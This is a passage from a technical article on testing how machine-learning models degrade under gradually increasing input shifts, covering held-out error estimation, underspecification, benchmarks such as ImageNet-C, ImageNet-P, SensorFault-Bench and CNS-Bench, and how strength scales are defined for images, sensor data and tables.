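# Testing how models cope with gradual change, using synthetic inputs close to real data

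## What these tests are and why a held-out test set is not enough

A machine-learning model is a program that has learned from examples to turn an input (a photograph, a heart trace, a row of a table, a question) into an answer. Its developers usually judge it by how often it is right on examples they kept out of its training. In a test of gradual change, the tester takes real inputs with known answers, alters them slightly, then a little more, and records at each step how many of the model's answers are still right. An altered input is a synthetic input made by changing a real one, or by using a generator to produce one that resembles real inputs but has one property changed. The tester is looking for brittleness, which is a large fall in performance after a small change in the input.

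### What a held-out score estimates

The held-out test does its own job well. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat it as a problem of statistical estimation. Let P be the distribution that produces pairs of an input X and a correct answer Y, let f be the model, and let ℓ be a loss, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The quantity of interest is the expected error:

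R(f; P) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

Nobody can compute this, because nobody has all the data that P could produce. The tester instead averages the loss over the held-out examples. For this average to be a valid estimate, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the examples must be independent of the models under test and drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. With 10,000 photographs and a true error of 5%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes. Repeated use of a test set weakens its independence from the models. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports critics' worry that researchers who compete on the same test set for years end up fitting their models to its quirks.

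Even a perfect estimate of a model's held-out performance applies only to P, the distribution the test data came from. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a good held-out score as a kind of contract that covers the model's average performance on future data from P, but not on data from elsewhere.

A stress test of the kind at issue here estimates a different quantity. Let Tₛ be an alteration of strength s, and let Pₛ be the distribution of the pairs (Tₛ(X), Y): altered inputs with their original answers. The target is now

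R(f; Pₛ) = E[ ℓ(f(Tₛ(X)), Y) ], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

At s = 0 the inputs are unchanged, so the two quantities are equal. At every other strength, the tester applies Tₛ to the held-out examples and takes the same average. Because every strength uses the same examples, a difference in the average between two strengths cannot come from a harder batch of photographs.

A held-out score is an average, so it can hide serious failures. In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) point out that a system with 99% accuracy may have its worst faults in the remaining 1%, and that an average counts a misread tin can on the road the same as a misread pedestrian. They recommend writing tests for specific corner cases and ranking failures by severity, as software engineers do. Their criticism also applies to an average score on a test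 set of foggy photographs.

### Three forms of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the joint distribution of inputs x and answers y in a model's training data and the joint distribution when the model is tested or used. A joint distribution can be factored as P(x)P(y|x) or as P(y)P(x|y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives the usual three forms of shift from these factorizations by holding one factor fixed while another changes.

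In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation P(y|x) between an input and its answer stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when the same kinds of object appear in darker images.

In a label shift, the frequencies of the answers change, but the inputs that go with each answer do not. *Survival analysis under label shift* gives a medical example in which prevention lowers the rate of infection, but the clinical picture of those who have the disease stays the same. A model trained before the prevention began would tend to predict too many infections.

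In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but their correct answers change. 1Cademy's *Concept Shift*, a study page based on the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of soft drinks, which Americans call "pop" in some regions and "soda" in others. A program's translation of the same sentence may therefore be right in one state and wrong in another.

A label-preserving alteration, one that leaves the correct answer unchanged, imitates a covariate shift. If the test set held fifty buses before fog was added, it still holds fifty afterwards, so the label frequencies stay the same, and the tester has decided in advance that a bus in fog still counts as a bus. Good results on such a test are therefore no evidence about label shift or concept shift. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that the covariate-shift assumption holds automatically when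 the input determines the answer. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) works with the more general case, in which the same input can go with different answers. Very thick fog creates that case by turning a bus and a lorry into the same grey rectangle. The relation between picture and answer has then weakened too, so the test no longer isolates a change in the inputs.

### Equal scores, different models

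The main argument against relying on held-out scores to pick the model that will do best in other conditions, such as fog, comes from D'Amour and colleagues. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with equally good held-out scores. Which one the developer gets then depends on accidents such as the network's random starting values. This is a problem when the models behave differently under a shift, as they often do.

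Their simplest illustration is a standard epidemic model, with no neural network. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. In the first weeks, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day and fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 1.5% with the second.

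D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier, a ResNet-50, fifty times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed between runs. They also fine-tuned a much larger pre-trained network, BiT, thirty times. Then they tested all the copies on ImageNet photographs altered at the highest of five strengths, and on ObjectNet, a set of new photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

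| Test set | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The fifty ResNets have nearly the same accuracy on unaltered photographs. On pixelated ones, the spread in accuracy is more than twenty times as wide, and a copy two standard deviations above the mean would score nearly ten points higher than one two standard deviations below it. Held-out accuracy did not help identify the copies that did better on altered photographs, since its correlation with accuracy was not distinguishable from zero on any of the altered sets.

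Every copy of the ResNet lost more than fifty points on pixelated images, so an unlucky seed does not explain the fall. Seeds account for the spread between copies, which is large for pixelation and small for brightness, and underspecification is directly about only this spread. D'Amour and colleagues add that changing the seed reaches only some of the models with equally good scores, so the measured spread is a conservative indicator of how much those models differ. Both findings lead a developer to the same practice, since neither the fall nor the spread is visible in the table's first row.

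The effect also appears with real equipment. The same researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random initialisation. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration (how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) on images from the four camera types in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on images from a fifth type that was absent from training. Only 287 images came from the fifth type, but a comparison that allowed for sample size still found more variation between copies on those images than on the standard test set.

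Underspecification differs from the older problem of models relying on misleading clues. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors drew around suspicious lesions. The held-out set also contained the ink, so a model had to use it to get the best score, and every well-trained copy would share the fault. In an underspecified problem, a sound model may be among the top scorers, but held-out scores can't be used to identify it.

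### One photograph in rising fog

Every alteration has a kind, such as fog, sensor noise, a different scanner or a new wording, and a strength, which is how much of it the tester applies. Papers use different terms for these. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) calls them the direction and degree of a shift. *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations* (Prakash, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), which tests models of tabular data at the bank Wells Fargo, calls the strength a budget. Strengths have no common unit across kinds, so level 3 of fog can't be compared with level 3 of blur.

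Suppose the tester wants to add fog to a photograph of a bus on a clear day. A program for this already exists. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying fifteen kinds of change, including fog, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths each. Their program generates a different fog pattern for every image, because real fog varies even at one density.

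The classifier first labels the clear photograph "bus". Its output is still "bus" at level 1, where a thin haze lies over the street, and at level 2. At level 3 the windows fade into the bodywork and the output changes to "lorry". A person can still see a bus in the picture, so the correct label is still "bus" and the output counts as an error. The failure point, which is the lowest level at which this classifier mislabels this photograph, is 3. The tester still runs levels 4 and 5, since a classifier may be wrong at one level and right at the next.

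The tester then repeats this for every photograph in the set and plots the share of right answers against the fog level. This plot is the degradation curve for fog. One minus the share at level s estimates R(f; Pₛ).

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *CNS-Bench*, using an image generator instead of drawn fog. They trained a ResNet-50 on photographs of ten kinds of object and raised snow, rain and fog separately on a scale up to 3. Accuracy stayed at around 95% up to 1.5 and began to drop from 2.0, most of all in fog, which can hide an object completely. Someone who stopped testing at 1.5 would have concluded that weather made no difference to this classifier.

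### Smooth decline, sudden collapse and slow drift

A model's scores on clean data and at one strength of change don't determine how it will score at other strengths. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two curves that match at those two points but differ elsewhere. They also found such differences in practice. In one experiment, they added noise to images of handwritten digits in ten equal steps and trained small networks only on the clean images and those with the faintest noise. Of twenty networks trained in the ordinary way, the three that did best at step 4 averaged 77.8% there, 47.7% at step 5 and 26.5% at step 6.

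Whether a model's accuracy declines smoothly or suddenly affects how it can be used. If accuracy slips by a point or two at each step, an operator can set a limit with some margin and tolerate a wrong guess about how thick the fog will be. If accuracy collapses, the same wrong guess causes far more errors, and measurements taken just below the point of collapse still look good. A sudden fall also needs explaining before anyone draws conclusions from it. Dünkel and colleagues found that failures accumulated gradually in snow, but that many classifiers failed at the same strength when images were given a cartoon style. They suggest that the classifiers may have switched to predicting "comic book", an ImageNet class.

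The tester's dial is different from drift, the slow change in data after a model goes into use. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) mentions that the heights and weights of populations have changed over the last century while the proportion of men and women has not. A tester can't set the strength of such a change or return it to zero for comparison. Drift may also change several things at once, including how often each label occurs and what the labels mean. The University of Pennsylvania lecture notes *distribution shift* treat change over time as a property largely separate from the three forms above.

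So a dial test can show whether a model declines gradually or suddenly under one kind of change, but not the date on which it will start to fail. For drift of that kind, the pattern of decline determines how much warning there will be. A monthly check on recent cases will catch a gradual decline, but if drift causes a sudden drop the day after a check, the model may keep failing for most of a month before the next one.

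### Adversarial examples and collected benchmarks

An adversarial example is an input that a person or an optimisation program has changed slightly to make a particular model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over ordinary changes, such as fog, chosen without reference to the model. They define adversarial robustness as minimum accuracy, measured under the most damaging change within a small size limit, which is found separately for each model. Prakash and colleagues mention an intermediate test that makes many random changes to an input and keeps the worst result, but even this doesn't search for the model's weak points.

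A model can handle ordinary image changes well and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Attackers had already defeated Adversarial Logit Pairing, a training method meant to defend against such examples, when Hendrycks and Dietterich tested it on ordinary changes. A network fine-tuned with it nevertheless changed its answers about 41% less often across sequences of slightly altered images. Steady accuracy as fog thickens therefore doesn't show that a model can withstand an attacker.

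Collected benchmarks of natural shifts, such as ObjectNet, consist of real photographs that differ from the training data. Their realism is a clear advantage, because the shifts are not simulated by a program, as when fog is drawn onto an image. However, they offer less control. As Li and colleagues observe, most such collections fix the strength of each shift, so they measure performance at a single strength and can't show how it changes as the shift grows. The collector's choices also matter. *Towards Systematic Evaluation in Machine Learning through Automated Stress Test Creation* presents a suite of naturally occurring stress tests and reports that different criteria for what goes into a test can lead to different conclusions.

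Real photographs also tend to differ in several respects at once. Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated weather images with OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs sorted by type of shift, including weather. Their classifier did worse on the real bad-weather photographs than on generated weather at any strength they tried. They attribute part of the gap to other differences in the photographs, such as image quality, size and noise. This is plausible, and they offer some evidence for it, but the gap could also arise because the generated weather is easier to classify than real weather.

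## Altering real inputs by a fixed rule

The simplest way to generate altered inputs is with a short program that has no learned parts. It applies the alteration Tₛ to each real input x at every strength s on a chosen grid, and stores each result with the original answer y. The files of CIFAR-10-C, a version of ImageNet-C with small images, follow this procedure. According to its download page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), each file of altered images starts with the 10,000 test images at strength 1 and ends with the same images at strength 5, and a single file of labels applies to all of them.

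Copying the answers avoids the cost of labeling the new inputs. Deciding what the number s should control is harder.

### Photographs: ImageNet-C

Several groups had already tested image networks on noisy or blurred photographs when Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C as a common standard in 2019. Its fifteen kinds of change fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
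- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Most of the fifteen kinds of alteration imitate something that happens to real cameras. For instance, Gaussian noise can appear in low light, and zoom blur can appear when the camera moves quickly towards an object. Applying each kind at five strengths gives 75 altered copies of each ImageNet validation photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on these fifteen kinds, and supply four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning a model before the test.

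A level from 1 to 5 is only an index into a list of settings. The software library yamle contains an adaptation of the original program with the following settings for full-size photographs.

| Kind of change | What the number sets | Value for no change | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation of the noise | 0 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
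| Shot noise | average light count for a white pixel | none (infinite) | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Fog | amount of fog added | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Contrast | share of the contrast kept | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Saturation | multiplier on colour intensity | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |

For Gaussian noise, the program rescales the pixel values to run from 0 to 1, adds a separate random number to each, and cuts off anything outside the range:

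x′ = clip(x + c·z, 0, 1), with z drawn from a standard normal distribution.

Here c is the number in the table. At level 1 a typical change is 0.08, or about 20 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. At level 5 it is about 97 steps, and roughly one in five mid-grey values ends up at black or full brightness.

Each level of noise is about one and a half times the level before it, but the first step starts from zero, so the jump from the clean photograph to level 1 is as large as the jump from level 3 to level 4. If one model begins to fail at a noise of 0.02 and another at 0.07, both have failed by level 1, and the benchmark can't distinguish them. Testing for brittleness under very small changes requires more noise levels near zero.

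Fog has a similar gap between the original photograph and level 1. The program adds the fog pattern and then darkens the result to fit the original range. A photograph that contains a pure white pixel keeps 40% of its original contrast at level 1 and 25% at level 5. Even level 1 fog is thicker than the thin haze in the bus example.

The same method is easy to apply to other kinds of images. *REOBench* (2025) applies it to satellite images, again with five levels, and adds changes found in such images, including cloud cover and missing stripes of data.

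### Small successive changes: ImageNet-P

ImageNet-C starts again from the clean photograph at every level. For a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich made sequences of more than thirty frames from each photograph, using ten kinds of change. In eight of them, the program alters the previous frame, so the changes build up. These eight are rotation, tilt, scale, brightness, snow, motion blur, zoom blur and translation, which slides the picture from right to left one pixel at a time. In the other two, Gaussian noise and shot noise, each frame is the clean photograph with new, very faint noise added.

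Each step is so small that a person would hardly notice it, and the frames stay close to ordinary photographs. ImageNet-P thus covers the region close to the original image that ImageNet-C skips. It measures how often the model's answer changes from one frame to the next (or, for noise, from the clean frame), not how often it is right. Even with such small steps, a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, changed its answer between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time when the program gradually rescaled the picture.

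### Sensor readings: a strength between 0 and 1

Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, replace the five levels with a continuous scale. Their benchmark, SensorFault-Bench, tests models that use the last 96 hours of readings from a set of sensors to forecast what comes next, such as a wind turbine's power output over the following six hours. The benchmark corrupts these readings in one of eight ways.

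It first puts all the sensors on a common scale by subtracting each one's average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. A strength s between 0 and 1 then sets the parameter θ of the fault by a straight line between two endpoints:

θ(s) = θ_min + s(θ_max − θ_min).

The endpoints below are those of the benchmark, and the middle column follows from the formula.

| Fault | What θ sets | s = 0 | s = 0.4 | s = 1 |
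|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | constant offset, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Attenuation | factor applied to the signal | 1 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Noise | standard deviation of the added noise | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Spike | height of one false peak, in standard deviations | 0 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Time stretch | resampling factor | 1 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Time compression | resampling factor | 1 | 0.64 | 0.1 |
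| Stuck sensor | share of the window frozen at one reading | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Missing data | share of the window lost on all sensors | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If a thermometer's readings have a standard deviation of 8 degrees, drift at strength s = 0.4 adds 2.4 degrees to every reading in the window. At the same strength, the missing-data alteration removes 19 of the 96 hours of readings, and the program fills the gap by repeating the last reading before it.

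For every fault except missing data, s also controls how many sensors are faulty. The noise fault is X′ = X + θ(s)(M ⊙ Z), where X is the table of readings, Z is a table of standard normal random numbers, and M contains a 1 for every reading of a faulty sensor and a 0 elsewhere (⊙ multiplies the tables entry by entry). The number of faulty sensors rises with s to half of those eligible. Of the wind turbine's 65 sensor channels, 13 are faulty at s = 0.4 and 26 at s = 0.8, so doubling s doubles both the noise and the number of sensors it affects. A steep degradation curve therefore wouldn't show whether the stronger noise or the additional faulty sensors caused the decline. Windmann and colleagues also define a version with a fixed share of faulty sensors, which separates the two effects.

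The forecasting target stays the same because a faulty sensor doesn't change what it measures. If a thermometer reads 2.4 degrees too high, tomorrow's temperature is unaffected, so any rise in error against the same target must come from the fault. The same altered numbers could also describe a day that really was 2.4 degrees warmer, but then the recorded future would be the wrong target, and the tester would need a simulator to work out the right one. For this reason, Windmann and colleagues exclude changes in the process itself.

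The endpoints are partly conventional. Some are based on recorded or injected faults. Aerospace studies, for instance, report sensors that shrink a signal to between 0.3 and 0.7 of its true size, and the benchmark goes slightly further, to 0.25. Windmann and colleagues had no such basis for the timing endpoints. They describe the top of every scale as a standard setting for stress tests and make no claim about how often such faults occur. They suggest that operators recalibrate it to the faults recorded on their own systems.

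### Tables: units, ranks and impossible records

All the pixels of a photograph share one scale, but a table of loan applications mixes incomes, ratios and counts of late payments. Prakash and colleagues handle this by measuring each change in standard deviations of its column. For applicant i and column j, the change is

Δxᵢⱼ = εᵢⱼ · b · σⱼ,

where ε is a standard normal random number, b is the strength and σⱼ is the standard deviation of the column. At b = 2%, almost all changes are smaller than 6% of a standard deviation.

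Adding the same dollar amount for every applicant suits some columns better than others. Suppose incomes follow a lognormal distribution (many modest incomes and a long tail of high ones) with a median of $40,000 and a standard deviation of about $50,000. The tester could raise every income by a tenth of a standard deviation ($5,000) or move every applicant up five percentiles.

| Applicant's rank | Original income | Raised by $5,000 | Moved up five percentiles |
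|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $14,700 | $19,700 (+34%) | $17,800 (+21%) |
| 50th percentile | $40,000 | $45,000 (+13%) | $44,100 (+10%) |
| 90th percentile | $108,700 | $113,700 (+5%) | $144,300 (+33%) |

The fixed sum is a third of the poorest applicant's income and a rounding error for the richest. The change in rank has the opposite fault, since high incomes lie far apart and five percentiles there cover more than $35,000. Prakash and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the noise in money but adapts its size. They divide the column into quantile bins, measure the spread s_q of the incomes in and around each bin, and replace σⱼ with

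σ̃ᵢⱼ = s_q · σⱼ / min(max s_q, σⱼ).

Incomes move little in the crowded middle of the distribution, where s_q is small, and more in the sparse tail. A tabular module of yamle more crudely multiplies the noise by the value itself. Zero values therefore never change, so an applicant with no debt still has none at any noise strength.

A larger difficulty is that columns depend on each other. Suppose an applicant has a monthly income of $4,000 and debt payments of $1,200, which gives a debt ratio of 0.30. If the program alters the columns independently, it may raise the income to $4,800 and the ratio to 0.36 but leave the payments unchanged. No applicant could have submitted this record, because $1,200 is 25% of $4,800, so a model's mistake on it would not be evidence about real applicants. If the table had no column for payments, the same two changes would produce a possible record, but it would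 describe a different person, whose debt payments are 44% higher.

Prakash and colleagues reduce the problem by drawing the random numbers for all columns together, with the correlations found in the original data. If unemployment tends to fall when inflation rises in the original economic data, it also tends to do so in the altered records. They find almost no difference between this method and independent noise at small strengths, but independent noise distorts the correlations faster as the strength grows. Correlated noise can't repair the loan record, though, because the debt ratio follows from income and payments by an exact formula. The tester has to alter only those two columns and then recompute the ratio.

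Whole numbers and categories cause additional problems. An applicant can't have 2.3 late payments, so Prakash and colleagues round whole-number columns after adding the noise. If the column has a standard deviation of 1 and the strength is 10%, the noise has to be five times its usual size before the rounded value changes, so in practice the column doesn't change. They therefore use larger noise for these columns. Categories can't be changed by a small amount. Changing "winter" to "summer" in a record makes its temperature implausible, so they advise against altering category columns unless the test requires it.

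Keeping the old answer is also harder to defend than it was for the bus. An applicant who defaulted while earning $4,000 a month might have repaid the loan if they had earned $4,800. Prakash and colleagues compare the model's new prediction with its prediction for the original record, so they don't need to know the right answer. They acknowledge that a model with a sharp but correct threshold can look unstable near that threshold.

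### What a strength scale needs

A degradation curve only makes sense if moving along its horizontal axis means applying more of the same change. The rule must therefore return the original input at zero strength, and a higher strength must always change the input further in the same direction. The sensor scale meets both conditions by construction. ImageNet-C meets them less strictly. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a photograph at level 1 of noise also has slight compression damage. Between levels 3 and 4 of fog, the amount of fog stays at 2.5 and only its pattern becomes rougher.

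Saturation is the clearest failure in the table of settings. Levels 1 and 2 drain colour from the photograph, while levels 3 to 5 exaggerate it. A saturation value of 1, which leaves the photograph unchanged, lies between levels 2 and 3, so accuracy could fall, recover and fall again even if the model is behaving normally. Splitting such a scale into two, one for each direction, would avoid this.

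The lack of a common unit across kinds of alteration matters even for two types of noise. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, dropped visibly from level 3 of Gaussian noise but only from level 4 of shot noise. The two have no simple conversion because shot noise grows with brightness, so the comparison depends on the photograph. At level 3, a mid-grey pixel gets slightly more shot noise than Gaussian noise, while a dark pixel gets only about half as much shot noise as Gaussian noise. Levels of Gaussian noise also differ between editions. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, yamle's strongest setting is 0.10, which is weaker than level 2 for full-size photographs.

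Some researchers try to make severity comparable across different kinds of change. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) uses three levels of Gaussian noise, chosen so that the damage looks comparable with that of its other changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network, on the same kind of change. Severity matched by eye or by AlexNet's errors may still be unequal for another model.

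How hard a fault is to handle also depends on the task. Using data from an electricity transformer, Windmann and colleagues kept the inputs and faults the same and changed only what the models had to forecast over the next 96 hours. For each of the seven forecasting methods, the worst fault was a stuck sensor or missing data when the target was all seven sensor channels, but noise or attenuation when the target was oil temperature alone.

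Since the scale isn't defined by difficulty, a tester can check whether difficulty rises with the strength of the change. *INCONVENIENT* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark of 200 tabular datasets. Its rule changes only the training data, to imitate a convenience sample such as records from a single hospital. A program fits a simple linear model to find how strongly each column is related to the answer, then picks a subset of training rows in which one of these relations looks stronger, weaker or reversed. The benchmark trains a model on this subset, tests it on data from the full population, and measures how much worse it does than a model trained on a representative sample.

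Rezaeimanesh and colleagues examined the three parameters that set the severity, using the 27 datasets that allowed every setting. They measured performance with R² for predicting numbers and AUC for predicting classes. Both equal 1 for a perfect model.

| Dial | What happened to the loss in performance |
|---|---|
| Smallest share of the training rows that the subset may contain | Fell steadily for every method as the share grew; at a share of 10% it was 0.09–0.23 in R² and 0.08–0.12 in AUC |
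| Importance of the distorted column | 0.18–0.29 in R² and 0.07–0.11 in AUC for the most important columns; under 0.07 and 0.04 for the least important |
| Size of the distortion | No reliable trend |

The third setting most resembles a measure of strength, since it sets how far the relation should move, from 1.15 to 5 times its original size when strengthened and from 0.9 down to 0.2 times when weakened. The more a relation was strengthened, the more it generally harmed models that predicted numbers, but further strengthening had no consistent effect on models that predicted classes. When relations were weakened, the pattern was more regular for models that predicted classes than for those that predicted numbers.

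Rezaeimanesh and colleagues think the likely cause is that picking rows to distort one relation also distorts the others, and they measured by how much. When they strengthened a relation, the remaining coefficients of the linear model typically shifted by 26% of their size for numbers and by 109% for classes, which fits the more erratic results for classes. The figures for weakening fit less well, because the side effects were again larger for classes (107% against 61%) but the trend was more regular.

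The selection procedure may be another reason. The program starts with the rows that distort the relation most and adds milder ones only if it has not reached the target. If the first batch already makes the relation five times as strong, the program stops there whether the target is 5 times or 1.15 times, and both settings return the same training set. Neither explanation has been tested directly, which would require changing one relation by a known amount while holding the others fixed.

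The importance dial has the opposite problem. It predicts the harm well, but turning it changes which column the program distorts, so it selects a kind of change and has no zero. A steady fall in performance is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a dial to be a strength scale. A tester who discards every scale on which performance doesn't fall steadily will never find a model that copes with the change.

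## Generating altered inputs with learned models

A fixed rule changes pixel values without regard to what they depict. This works for sensor noise, which affects a dog and the wall behind it alike, but it works less well for snow. ImageNet-C's program draws flakes over the whole photograph, but real snow also settles on the dog's back and hides the grass, so where it belongs depends on what is in the picture. A new medical scanner is even harder to imitate, because a tester would need a formula for all the differences at once. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) lists resolution, contrast, the patient's position and the markings on the image among the things that vary between scanners and imaging protocols.

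Testers often simply change an image's brightness or contrast instead of using a learned model. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, object that developers routinely apply the same changes to training images, so a model trained this way may look more robust than it is.

A generative model can alter images without a formula. It learns from a large collection of images how snow or a particular scanner makes a picture look, then produces new pictures with that look. However, the tester loses the guarantee that only the intended property changes. A formula for contrast changes only contrast, but a generator that adds snow may also change other things that tended to accompany snow in the images it learned from.

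### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes each real picture x₀ with random noise ε in a proportion that depends on a step number t:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε.

The factor ᾱₜ is close to 1 at the first step and close to 0 at the last, where almost nothing of the picture remains. A network learns to predict the noise from the noisy picture, the step number and a text description. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs the steps backwards, removing some of the predicted noise each time. The text steers the predictions, so the prompt "a picture of a school bus" should produce a picture of a school bus.

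A diffusion model forms the layout of a picture in the first, noisiest steps and adds textures and details later. If the program reuses the same random numbers, the same prompt gives the same picture. A tester can then adjust the network slightly and see how a particular object in the picture, such as a bus, changes.

### CNS-Bench: a dial for snow

Dünkel and colleagues built CNS-Bench with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 2.0. Each series begins with a generated picture at strength 0 and continues with altered versions of it at strengths 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Because the benchmark contains no photographs, the starting pictures need to resemble those in ImageNet.

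Pictures generated from ordinary prompts differed too much from ImageNet photographs, so Dünkel and colleagues searched for a new "word" for each class, a vector in the model's text space that made the model as good as possible at removing noise from ImageNet photographs of that class. They compared the two methods on 100 classes using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the image features of two collections differ. The new words reduced the distance to ImageNet from 33.8 to 27.1 and raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on the unaltered generated pictures from 0.68 to 0.74.

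The dial is a small set of extra weights. For every pair of a class and a kind of change, the researchers trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a compact set of matrices that the program adds to the network's own. If θ stands for the original weights and s for the strength, the altered network has the weights

θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA.

Training pushes the adapted network, which receives only the class c as its prompt, towards pictures that also fit a longer description c₊, such as "school bus in heavy snow":

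p_θ*(X | c) ∝ p_θ(X | c) · p_θ(X | c₊)^η.

The exponent η stays fixed during training, and the tester later adjusts s to vary the amount of snow. Each class has its own adapter, so snow can lie differently on a bus and on a husky. Covering 100 classes and 14 kinds of change this way took 1,400 adapters and about 2,000 hours of GPU time.

The adapter is active only for the last 75% of the steps, when the outline of the bus is largely in place, so it mainly changes surfaces and surroundings. If it were on from the start, it could produce a different bus in a different street. Adding "in heavy snow" to the prompt can do the same, and it doesn't allow intermediate amounts of snow. Dünkel and colleagues also tried moving gradually from one text description to the other, but for some classes the pictures became unrealistic or the snow didn't increase steadily.

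The formula doesn't guarantee that a higher strength s means more snow. When Dünkel and colleagues raised s by 0.5, CLIP's measure of how well the picture matched the intended change increased in 73% of cases. People they asked could clearly see the change in 24% of the pictures at strength 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. A classifier whose accuracy holds up to strength 1 has therefore mostly coped with pictures in which a person can't clearly see any change. The flat start of the weather curves for ten kinds of object calls for similar caution, although the adapters in that experiment were active for 85% of the steps and may have taken effect sooner.

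### Removing pictures that have lost their object

At high strengths the adapter sometimes destroys the object. In one picture, for example, the saxophone was no longer recognisable. Dünkel and colleagues remove such pictures with four automatic checks. Two use CLIP to compare the picture with a text, which names only the class in one check and both the class and the change in the other. The remaining two compare the picture with its version at strength 0, one using image features from CLIP and the other using those from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. The program discards a picture if it fails two of the four checks.

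To evaluate this filter, they generated 24,000 pictures with snow or in cartoon style. After setting aside bad starting pictures and easy cases, they had two people label each of the 2,700 that remained. The filter removed 88% of the wrong-class pictures and 12% of the valid ones. A filter using only CLIP's text comparison removed 90% of the wrong-class pictures and 36% of the valid ones.

From a batch of 900 valid pictures and 100 that have lost their object, the CLIP filter would keep 576 valid pictures and 10 wrong ones, while the combined filter would keep 792 and 12. The valid pictures that the CLIP filter removes tend to be the hard ones, so a ResNet-50's accuracy appeared to fall less than it did on the hand-labelled pictures. With the combined filter, the accuracy curve stayed close to the hand-labelled one. However, the same labelled pictures were used to choose the filter and to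 score it, and they cover only two of the fourteen kinds of change.

Of 420,000 generated pictures, 192,168 remained after filtering, 32,028 at each strength. The counts are equal because a series was kept only if its pictures at every strength were valid. This makes the strengths comparable, but if the strongest snow hides a bus, for example, the milder versions are dropped too. The benchmark therefore favours pictures that remain valid under heavy alteration. In a final check of 300 random pictures, people found three that didn't show their class.

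### What more than 40 classifiers did

The fourteen changes are eight styles (cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo) and six conditions (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm). The table shows the accuracy of five of the classifiers, in per cent, averaged over all fourteen changes. ViT-B/16 and DeiT3-B are transformers of the same size, but DeiT3-B was trained with a newer recipe. ConvNeXt-B is a modern convolutional network.

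| Classifier | s = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 90 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 72 |
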